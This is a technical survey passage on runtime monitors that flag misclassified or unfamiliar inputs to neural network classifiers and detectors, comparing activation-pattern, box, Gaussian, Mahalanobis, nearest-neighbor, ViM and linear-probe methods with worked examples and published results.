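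Grewal and colleagues later tested Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of separately trained steering networks in the same simulator. These methods detected 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, and the ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. Grewal and colleagues call both methods white-box, although an ensemble needs only its members' outputs. The ensembles' success is therefore evidence for using information about the model, but not for reading its activations. An ensemble also requires training several networks and running all of them in the car. To use Monte Carlo dropout, the researchers had to add layers to the network, which a gray-box monitor may not do.

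### Faults that the monitor shares with the model

A monitor that reads the model's activations depends on what the model has learned, so it can fail on the same inputs as the model. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs, for which every possible answer is wrong. They tried to detect the dogs with a common method that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training classes. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the two produced similar activations.

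If two inputs produce identical activations in the last hidden layer, no formula applied to those activations can tell the inputs apart. Let *e*(*x*) be these activations for an input *x*, and let *s*(*e*(*x*)) be the score the monitor calculates from them. If *e*(dog) = *e*(cat), the two scores are equal for every *s*. The network also calculates its logits from *e*(*x*), so the maximum softmax probability and the energy score are the same for both inputs too.

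In practice, the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images rarely coincide exactly, but they can overlap. Li and colleagues estimated the overlap by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. They gave it examples of both, which a real monitor would not have. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of unfamiliar objects. Their claim that the remaining error is irreducible is too strong, because a more flexible classifier, or one that reads an earlier layer, might separate more of the images.

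### Does combining signals help?

Designers can try to offset one signal's weaknesses by adding other signals. Li and colleagues added the maximum softmax probability to the distance score. For some networks, the sum was better than either score at detecting pictures of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other datasets. These mixed results are not surprising, because the network calculates the softmax probability from the same activations that the distance score uses, so the sum can use that information better but contains nothing new about the input.

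Earlier layers are more promising because they may contain details that later layers discard. The network in the dog example might respond to the shape of a snout in an early layer even if its last layer hardly distinguishes dogs from cats. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor for object detection in laser data. It found missed objects better with earlier layers than with the last one. But all layers depend on the same sensor and training data, so if glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, no layer contains information about the pedestrian.

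Input monitors don't depend on the model's weights, so they can work when its activations are misleading. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise to their runway images, the logit-based monitor missed most of the model's errors, while the image-property monitor rejected every image.

Safety engineers want a component and its checker to be independent so that a single cause is unlikely to disable both. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one of 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). If they have exactly the same weaknesses, both miss one in 100, and the second detector adds nothing. Independence is most valuable for very rare failures, which engineers can't observe often enough to measure directly. If the two components fail independently, engineers can measure each one's failure rate and multiply the two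 to estimate how often both fail.

This multiplication isn't valid for a gray-box monitor, because the inputs that confuse the model may also confuse the monitor. Engineers have to measure how many of the model's actual errors the monitor catches:

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong).

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and the monitor accepts 10% of those errors, the residual hazard is 0.1%. If the monitor accepts 80% of the errors because it shares the model's weaknesses, the hazard rises to 0.8%. Testing the monitor only on noise and fog can't show which figure applies to unfamiliar animals.

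Some checks are more independent of the monitored network than others. SPROUT's additional networks have their own weights but learn from the same examples, so a gap in the data can affect all of them. A laser scanner has less in common with a camera and may detect an obstacle that glare hides from the camera, but it can't read the number on a speed-limit sign. If the camera image is clear but the monitored network misreads the number, the only warning may come from that network's activations or from a second network.

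## How can a monitor remember which activations are normal?

To recognize abnormal activations, a monitor needs a record of normal ones. The most direct way to build this record is to run the trained network on its training images again and collect the activations. A new image almost never produces exactly the same numbers, so designers store a simplified description that also covers similar activations. The monitor then rejects any input whose activations fall outside this description. It will reject nearly every new image if the description is too narrow and none if it is too broad.

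### On/off patterns

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) stores one bit per unit. It is for ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A unit's bit is 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a layer with activations of 2.1, 0 and 0.4 has the pattern 101. The monitored layer is close to the output, where units tend to respond to more meaningful features than in early layers.

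For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in that class's set. Cheng and colleagues call this set a comfort zone and widen it using the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. A zone of distance γ contains every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a stored pattern. If the only stored pattern is 001, the zone of distance 1 also contains 101, 011 and 000.

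Widening makes the set much larger. In a layer of 40 units, each pattern has 40 neighbors at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2. Cheng and colleagues therefore store the set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), which works like a flow chart. Each step checks whether one unit is on, and every path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges branches that continue in the same way and leaves out checks that make no difference. The set containing 001 and 101, for example, needs no check of the first unit. Removing the check of each unit separately and combining the resulting sets is also a quick way to widen a zone by one step. Looking up a pattern takes at most one check per unit, however many patterns the set contains.

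Some sets still need a very large diagram. Its size depends on the order of the checks, and Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The practical limit is around 200 units. For larger layers, the 2018 paper suggests watching only the units that most affect the score of the class in question, as measured by the gradient. In the last hidden layer, that gradient is the weight connecting the unit to the class. The tutorial also describes a later monitor that stores the patterns as plain arrays instead of a diagram, and a graphics processor compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel.

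The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a layer of 40 units. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, labeled images held back from training.

| Distance allowed | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

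The last column is calculated from the others. At distance 0, images that raised an alarm and were misclassified make up 0.82% of all images (7.66% × 10.70%), which is 69% of the 1.19% that the network got wrong. At distance 2, they make up only 0.19%. The paper emphasizes that with the wider zone, the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its alarms are real errors. But the wider zone also misses most of the errors that the narrow zone caught. Per 10,000 images, the number of alarms falls from 766 to 60, and of the 119 errors, the monitor catches 19 instead of 82.

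The second test used the German traffic sign benchmark (GTSRB). Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign that tracked a quarter of the layer's 84 units.

| Distance allowed | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of exactly 240 images. If that is right, widening the zone from distance 0 to 3 reduced the alarms from 79 to 11 and the errors caught only from 8 to 6. That is a much better trade-off than on the digits, but it is based on only a few errors, and the table does not show how many errors the monitor missed at every distance.

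### Boxes around the activations

An on/off pattern treats activations of 0.1 and 50 as the same. The box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues keeps more of this information because it stores the range of each unit's values. They build it in three steps for each class:

1. Run the network on the training data and collect the watched layer's activations for every example of the class that the network classifies correctly.
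2. Divide these activations into clusters with k-means, a method that groups points around a given number of centers. Keep adding clusters until another one improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every unit. These ranges form a box.

During operation, the monitor takes the class that the network predicts and checks whether the new activations lie inside any of that class's boxes. Activations fall outside a box if even one unit is out of range. The monitor accepts the answer if at least one box contains the activations and rejects it otherwise. Designers can also have it watch several layers, and it then accepts an answer only if every layer passes.

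Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with two classes and a watched layer of two units. Four training examples of the first class produce the activations (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With a single cluster, the box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The second class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns three new inputs to the first class, the monitor accepts the one with activations (0.45, 0.47). It rejects (0.2, 0.4), which is outside both boxes, and (0.02, 0.3), which is in the second class's box.

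To test the monitor, they trained networks on only some of the classes in a dataset and treated the others as novel. The datasets were digits, pictures of clothes, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their comparison included softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, which did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes. For the digits, monitoring the last hidden layer was enough when the network was trained on many classes, but with few classes a combination of layers detected more novel inputs than any single layer.

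The boxes are also easy to tune. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms. On the traffic signs, which have fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%, because the ranges had not settled. They also tried balls, which were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, but some units vary much more than others. "Octagons", which add limits on pairs of units, fit more tightly but took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes in four layers beat octagons in one layer on both detection and false alarms.

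The box monitor checked each image in less than a millisecond on a laptop. It took 2 seconds to check 10,000 digits, while the pattern monitor took 17. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units, so its limit can be well below 200 units. Henzinger and colleagues report that the box monitor took 8 seconds to build and the pattern monitor 48, but their runtime table lists another 159 seconds for clustering the digits. With clustering included, the box monitor took longer to build.

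### What the guarantees cover

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. The first is that it always accepts the network's prediction for an input that was used to build the monitor. This is true by construction, since each box contains all the points it was built from. (Training images that the network misclassified are not used, so the monitor may reject them.)

The second proposition concerns boxes that have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so it warns only when the input does not belong to the predicted class.

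Both propositions limit false alarms but not missed errors. A monitor with infinitely large boxes would satisfy both, since it would accept every training input and never give a false warning, but it would also miss every error. An activation inside a box shows only that each unit's value is within a range seen before. The network may still be wrong, either because the box includes empty space between the training points or because the network processes a strange image just like a familiar one. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running another detection method in parallel.

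Nobody can confirm convergence from a finite dataset either. Suppose the network responds to new images just as it does to its training images. If a box contains *n* training images, the chance that a new one sets a record high or low for a particular unit is at most 2/(*n* + 1). For 40 units and 5,000 images, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1.6%. For 500 images, the limit is 16%. Dividing a class into more clusters makes the boxes tighter but leaves fewer images in each, which leads to more false alarms.

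Boxes can support a guarantee about accepted inputs if engineers can describe a dangerous output in advance. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, another group introduced box monitors for this purpose at about the same time. Proving something about a whole network for every possible image is usually too hard. It is easier to start at the watched layer and prove that no activations inside the box lead to a dangerous output. The monitor then checks during operation that the activations are inside the box.

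For example, suppose a steering command is twice the first unit's activation minus the second's. If the box limits the first activation to between 0.3 and 0.52 and the second to between 0.45 and 0.51, the command must be between 0.09 and 0.59. Engineers can therefore rule out a command above 0.6 for any accepted image. They still don't know whether a command of 0.5 is right for the road in front of the car.

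### Gaussian intervals

A single odd training image can stretch a box permanently. Suppose 99 images give a unit activations with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another image gives it an activation of 9, which extends the box to 9. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) proposed intervals that are less sensitive to such outliers. The method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each class and unit, and treats values from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ as normal. In the example, the odd image raises the upper limit only from 3.0 to about 3.8.

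If the values follow a bell curve, this interval contains about 95% of them. If a monitor checked 40 independent units and required all of them to be in range, only 13% of normal images would pass (0.95⁴⁰). The monitor therefore counts the units in range and raises an alarm if there are too few.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the two monitors on the datasets that Henzinger and colleagues had used, setting the voting threshold so that both had similar false-alarm rates. The Gaussian monitor mostly did at least as well as the box monitor, and it did clearly better on CIFAR-10. On the digits, it detected 44.6% of novel inputs from the fifth layer alone (with a false-alarm rate of 8.7%), 73.5% from the eighth (6.4%) and 80.0% from layers five to eight together (9.8%). The paper defines the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that were false, but also equates it with the share of normal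 inputs rejected, which is a different quantity. Both monitors occasionally have low detection rates and high false-alarm rates, which Hashemi and colleagues consider a problem for industrial use.

The Gaussian monitor checks each unit separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. If two units are always both low or both high, an input that makes one low and the other high still gets two votes for normal. Boxes built around separate clusters would exclude it. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas by clustering the activations first and then calculating Gaussian intervals for each cluster.

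They also tested the monitors on the network's actual errors instead of on novel classes, measuring how many errors each monitor caught when its threshold was set to accept 90% of correctly classified images. The table shows the results for ordinary test images that the network misclassified.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 errors caught | Traffic-sign errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gaussian monitor, second-to-last hidden layer | 10.82% | 41.13% |
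| Gaussian intervals without clusters, last hidden layer | 5.20% | 21.65% |
| Gaussian intervals with three clusters, last hidden layer | 21.71% | 49.93% |

A monitor that rejected 10% of all images at random would catch 10% of the errors. The original Gaussian monitor was therefore hardly better than chance on CIFAR-10, and the version without clusters was worse. Clustering helped a lot, but the combined monitor still missed nearly four in five errors. It did better on the traffic signs, catching half of the errors on ordinary images and 97% of those caused by changes in contrast.

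Monitoring only the most influential quarter of the units slightly reduced the share of CIFAR-10 errors caught, to 19.59%. Where the monitor read the values mattered far more. The results above for the last hidden layer use values from just before the ReLU function. When Hashemi and colleagues read that layer after ReLU, even their best clustered version caught just 1.58% of the CIFAR-10 errors. A likely reason is that ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the monitor can't distinguish a unit that was barely off from one that was strongly suppressed.

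The paper also tested a distance score that models all the units jointly. It caught 24.21% of the CIFAR-10 errors without clustering, slightly more than the combined monitor, and clustering made it worse.

### Boxes for wrong answers

All these monitors learn only from examples that the network classified correctly. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem build a second set of boxes for each class from training examples that the network wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor accepts activations that are only in a box for correct answers, returns "uncertainty" for those in both kinds of box, and rejects the rest.

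In one example, a layer has two units. The activations for correct answers in one class form two clusters, one with values between about 0.06 and 0.22 and the other between 0.61 and 0.79, and each cluster gets its own box. The activations for wrong answers form a box between them, from 0.281 to 0.389. An input with activations (0.14, 0.13) is in the first correct box, so the monitor accepts it. An input with activations (0.58, 0.56) is in none of the boxes, so the monitor rejects it. Without clustering, a single box around all the correct answers would also contain the box of wrong answers and the point (0.58, 0.56), which the monitor would then accept.

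Frequent "uncertainty" verdicts can therefore mean that the boxes are too coarse. They can also mean that the network does not separate right from wrong answers in that layer, in which case smaller boxes won't help. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into equal cells and count how many the smaller boxes touch, which gives an estimate of how much of the large box they cover. Designers can add clusters until most of the empty space is gone and then check whether any overlap remains.

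Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit network, one for every combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothes. The monitors rarely raised false alarms, but they missed many of the clothes. Using more clusters often reduced these misses, though for some digits the setting made almost no difference. The output layer was the best to monitor in the digit network, while in a network trained on clothes it was usually the fourth layer from the end. They conclude that designers need to tune the monitors separately for each class and layer.

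The boxes for wrong answers were also built from little data. The digit network was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 errors, or 14 per class. A network that is more accurate on its training data gives such a monitor fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Allowing for small changes in the input

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that slight changes in daylight caused false alarms outside the standard datasets, on a laboratory race track where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. At ten images per second, even a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

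Cheng's solution is to store all the activations that a slightly changed training image could produce. For each training image, the designer allows every input value to change by up to Δ and calculates bounds on the resulting activations, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.3, its value is 0.7. If each input can change by 0.1, the value can range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the box has to include that whole range. In a pattern monitor, a unit that could be either on or off within these bounds counts as "don't care", and the monitor stores both possibilities. Cheng also describes patterns that use two bits per unit to record which of four intervals the value falls in.

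An alarm then guarantees that no training input lies within Δ of the new one in every coordinate. Designers can also apply the changes at a hidden layer, in which case the guarantee refers to that layer's values. On the race track, the method reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that is a drop from about one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms and hardly ever raised a warning. As with ordinary boxes, the guarantee does not cover errors that raise no alarm.

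### From a yes-or-no answer to a score

A box monitor gives the same verdict whether one unit is barely out of range or hundreds are far outside. It also produces no score, which makes it hard to compare with other methods by AUROC. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count the values that are out of range and take the lowest count among the predicted class's boxes:

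*s*(*x*) = min over boxes *c* of the number of values *i* with φᵢ(*x*) < *L*꜀ᵢ or φᵢ(*x*) > *U*꜀ᵢ.

Here φᵢ(*x*) is a value the monitor reads, and *L*꜀ᵢ and *U*꜀ᵢ are its limits in box *c*. The original monitor accepts only inputs with a score of 0. The best version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's softmax values. This helps when the network's output is split between several classes.

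Yahiaoui and colleagues also extend the boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For each filter, they store its lowest value, its highest value and the share of positions where it is active. Storing a range for each position would make the monitor react whenever an object moved slightly. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, so a class with 5,000 images gets about 70 boxes.

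They tested the score on OpenOOD, a benchmark that measures how well a method detects unfamiliar images. "Near" images show objects similar to those in the training data, while "far" images come from very different datasets, such as digits or textures. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 kinds of objects, and ImageNet-1K contains photographs of 1,000. The table gives AUROC values for the averaged score.

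| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Box score | Maximum softmax | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.951 | 0.852 | 0.965 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.786 | 0.760 | 0.814 |

Boxes can thus compete with the best methods on images that are very different from the training data (far images). Their advantage over the softmax is much smaller on images that resemble the training data (near images), and on CIFAR-100 it disappears. Monitoring the last three convolutional layers as well as the last hidden one raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.835 to 0.900 for far images but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.771 for near images. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which similar objects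 share. The benchmark counts unfamiliar images as the bad cases, rather than the network's errors.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) also applies boxes to language models. It places them on the small extra layers that developers add when adapting a model to a subject, and widens them until the monitor accepts 95% of familiar questions.

### Object detectors

Most of the monitors above use a classifier's single answer per image to choose which stored set to check. An object detector such as YOLO gives many answers per image, because it divides the image into a grid and each cell can propose objects. Each proposal has a class and a bounding box, which here means a rectangle in the image, not a range of activations. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues suggested that their pattern monitor should carry over directly to YOLO because of this grid, but they did not test it.

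One way to adapt an activation monitor to object detection is to check each detection separately, as Dario and colleagues did in their runway experiment with boxes around the logits. This can catch a detection with the wrong class or of a nonexistent object. Missed objects are harder to catch because there is no detection to check and no predicted class to look up. A monitor doesn't need a predicted class if it stores one set of activations for all images, as on Cheng's race track, where the network's output was a path and not a class. An alarm then applies to the whole image and does not indicate which object is wrong or missing. A street scene can also contain any number of objects in any arrangement, so a set that covers all normal scenes may be too broad to exclude much.

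*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combines two of the output checks described earlier: whether an object's size is plausible for its place in the image, and whether objects stay consistent from frame to frame. For the first check, the monitor divides the image into regions and records which objects the training labels place in each one. Like a box monitor, it stores a summary of the training data, but it summarizes the labels instead of the activations. The second check can reveal a missing object if the detector found it in earlier frames, whereas checking only the remaining detections could not.

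## How do distance scores and trained probes judge an activation?

Distance scores take combinations of unit values into account, whereas range monitors check each unit separately. Both distance scores and trained probes return a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, but probes learn from examples which activations go with wrong answers.

### Distance to the class means

Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on images of one class. Their correlation is 0.9, so they are nearly always high together or low together. A box from −2 to 2 contains both (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), although images of this class almost never produce (1.5, −1.5). The Mahalanobis distance tells the two points apart:

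*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *μ* is their mean for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. For two units with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

*d*² = (*h*₁² + *h*₂² − 2ρ*h*₁*h*₂) / (1 − ρ²).

The squared distance is (4.5 − 4.05) / 0.19, or about 2.4, for (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5 + 4.05) / 0.19, or 45, for (1.5, −1.5). If the activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 31% of normal inputs have a larger distance than (1.5, 1.5), but only one in six billion has a larger distance than (1.5, −1.5).

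Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a monitor for trained classifiers:

1. Run the network on its training images and calculate the mean activations of each class.
2. Subtract the class mean from each image's activations and calculate a single covariance matrix from all the differences.
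3. For a new input, calculate the distance to every class mean and use the smallest as the score.
4. Reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of familiar images.

All classes share one covariance matrix because a single class rarely has enough images for its own. A thousand images can't vary in 2,048 independent directions, so a matrix estimated from them for a layer of 2,048 units would have no inverse. Even a shared matrix may lack one, for example if a unit never activates on the training data. Implementations then use a pseudo-inverse, as *Igeood* (2022) explains. But a pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the training activations never varied, so the distance would not change if that unit activated on a new input.

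The method assumes that the activations of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such clouds would give class probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax layer calculates. The term *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* cancels out of these probabilities because it is the same for every class, which helps explain why the softmax can be confident about an input that is far from all the classes. But a network with a softmax layer can have activations of many other shapes, so having a softmax layer doesn't show that the assumption is true.

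In one test, Lee and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.967 for ODIN. It reached 0.991 when they made a small change to the input, similar to ODIN's, and took a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. They set the weights by training a classifier on validation samples, so this version needs examples of both normal and abnormal inputs.

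In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the distance works well for some networks and badly for others. They found that the overall size of the activations often varies far more than a shared bell curve allows. In many networks, inputs with small activations get small distances whether they are familiar or not. Plain black images tend to produce small activations, so the monitor may accept them. On one network, the monitor failed 10 of 17 tests on simple artificial images by accepting at least 10% of the images in each.

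The remedy is to divide each list of activations by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) before every other step. This turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). With this change, the monitor passed all 17 tests, and results improved for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks.

### Distance to the nearest training activations

A mean can be a poor description of a class. Suppose a unit has activations of 0, 1, 9 and 10 on four training images. A new activation of 5 equals the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although it is unlike any of the four. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this by comparing the new activations with the training activations themselves. The monitor stores the activations of every training image, each divided by its length, and calculates

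*r*ₖ = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖,

where *z* is the new input's activations after the same division and *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest stored entry. They used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet. With a large *k*, a single odd training image is not enough to make similar inputs look normal.

Designers set the threshold using only normal data. In the procedure from *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), they calculate *r*ₖ for each of *n* reference examples, sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one at position *n*(1 − α), where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 examples and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.

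On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbor monitor of Sun and colleagues accepted 54.7% of unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At the same acceptance rate for familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 87.4% of unfamiliar images and the maximum softmax probability accepted 67.0%. In a network trained with a different objective, not dividing activations by their length raised the share of unfamiliar images the nearest-neighbor monitor accepted by 61 percentage points.

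Published results disagree about which distance is better. Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Müller and Hein also used a ResNet-50 but found the opposite order, with 49.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 67.8% for nearest neighbors. The two groups used different sets of unfamiliar images and possibly different weights, so engineers can't pick a score from published rankings without testing it on their own model.

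### Virtual-logit matching

The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations by weights and adds constants to get the logits. If it turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits, there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the activations can change without affecting any logit. A strange image can therefore have ordinary logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the logits with a measure of what they miss, in four steps:

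1. Subtract a fixed vector *o* from all activations, chosen so that the last layer no longer needs its constants.
2. Find the *D* directions in which the shifted training activations extend furthest. The matrix *R* contains the remaining directions, and the residual *r* = ‖*R*ᵀ(*h* − *o*)‖ measures how far an input extends along them.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get a "virtual logit" for an extra class, "unfamiliar". The constant is the average highest logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.
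4. Calculate the softmax probability of the extra class:

ViM = exp(α*r*) / (Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(α*r*)).

In the example with two correlated units, the main direction is the diagonal on which both units are equal. The residual is 0 for (1.5, 1.5) and about 2.12 for (1.5, −1.5). Suppose the last layer uses only the first unit, so both points have the same logits, 4, 1 and 0, and no output monitor can distinguish them. With α = 2, the virtual logits are 0 and 4.24, and the ViM scores are 0.017 and 0.54.

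ViM ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score plus α*r*, so an input becomes more suspicious if its logits are low or its residual is large. Designers have to choose *D*. Wang and colleagues recommend 1,000 for layers with at least 2,048 units, and *In or Out?* (2023) follows that recommendation. On one large network, Wang and colleagues report that ViM achieved a mean AUROC of 0.909 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the next-best method.

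### What the distance scores cost

The table gives the memory each score needs for a 2,048-unit layer, 1,000 classes and a million training images, at four bytes per number. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar images each score accepted, averaged over the 44 networks Müller and Hein tested, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

| Score | What the monitor stores | Memory | Unfamiliar images accepted |
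|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Only a threshold | Almost none | 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and a covariance matrix | 25 MB | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis after dividing by length | Class means and a covariance matrix | 25 MB | 34.9% |
| *k*-th nearest neighbor | Activations of every training image | 8.2 GB | 48.9% |
| ViM | 1,048 directions | 9 MB | 41.9% |

With the full training set, the nearest-neighbor monitor would need too much memory for many embedded computers, but Sun and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with a random 1% of the training images, which need only 82 MB. Classifying an image took 7.04 milliseconds with the softmax score or the 1% sample, 10.31 with the full search and 35.83 with the Mahalanobis distance. Some of the Mahalanobis time may be avoidable, because a monitor can transform the activations once so that the units become uncorrelated, and then compute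 only ordinary distances to the class means. ViM requires about as much computation as the classifier's last layer.

Distance scores need only normal data, although the Mahalanobis distance also needs class labels. Even the best of these scores failed to flag about a third of unfamiliar images.

### Testing the distance on real errors

A safety monitor also has to catch wrong answers on familiar kinds of images. *SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) tested the Mahalanobis distance on this task. For each class, they calculated a mean and a covariance matrix from the values before the ReLU function, using only training images that the network classified correctly. Their monitor measures the distance only to the class the network predicts.

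The network misclassified 196 of 10,000 handwritten digits. When monitoring the last hidden layer, SafetyCage flagged 117 of these errors (60%) and 526 correct answers (5.4%), so about 18% of the flagged answers were wrong.

The bell-curve assumption failed here too. A threshold that should have rejected 5% of correct answers rejected 23% of them. Setting the threshold from the distances observed on training images, without assuming how they were distributed, lowered the false-alarm rate to 5% and still caught 57% of the errors.

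Johnsen and Remonato then trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10, where it was right only 49% of the time. SafetyCage did about as well as random guessing at spotting the wrong answers, because their activations lay among those for correct ones.

### Linear probes

If engineers have examples of errors, they can train a monitor to look for whatever distinguishes them, even if it is not distance from the mean. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into an estimated probability of error:

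*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

For example, with weights of 1 and −2, a constant of −0.5 and activations of 2.1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and *p* is about 0.69.

To train the probe, engineers run the model on labeled examples and record its activations. They set *y* = 1 where the model is wrong and *y* = 0 where it is right. A standard optimization procedure then adjusts *w* and *b*, but none of the model's own weights, to minimize the average of

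−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*).

For a wrong answer, this penalty is 0.05 if the probe returns 0.95 and 3.0 if it returns 0.05. *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) recommends using examples that the model did not train on, since a model is often unusually accurate on its training data. Even these examples may contain few errors. A classifier that is right on 98% of 10,000 images makes only 200 errors, while a probe on a layer of 2,048 units has 2,049 numbers to learn. The probe can easily fit accidental features of those errors, so designers often penalize large weights or give it fewer inputs.

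Johnsen and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* is the number of errors caught, *FN* the number missed, *FP* the number of false alarms and *TN* the number of correct answers accepted. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that guesses. It is useful when errors are rare, because a monitor can't get a high value by accepting everything. For SafetyCage on the digits, the coefficient is 0.31.

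However, the coefficient doesn't reflect how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm and the probe's probabilities are accurate, the monitor should reject every answer with *p* above 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05.

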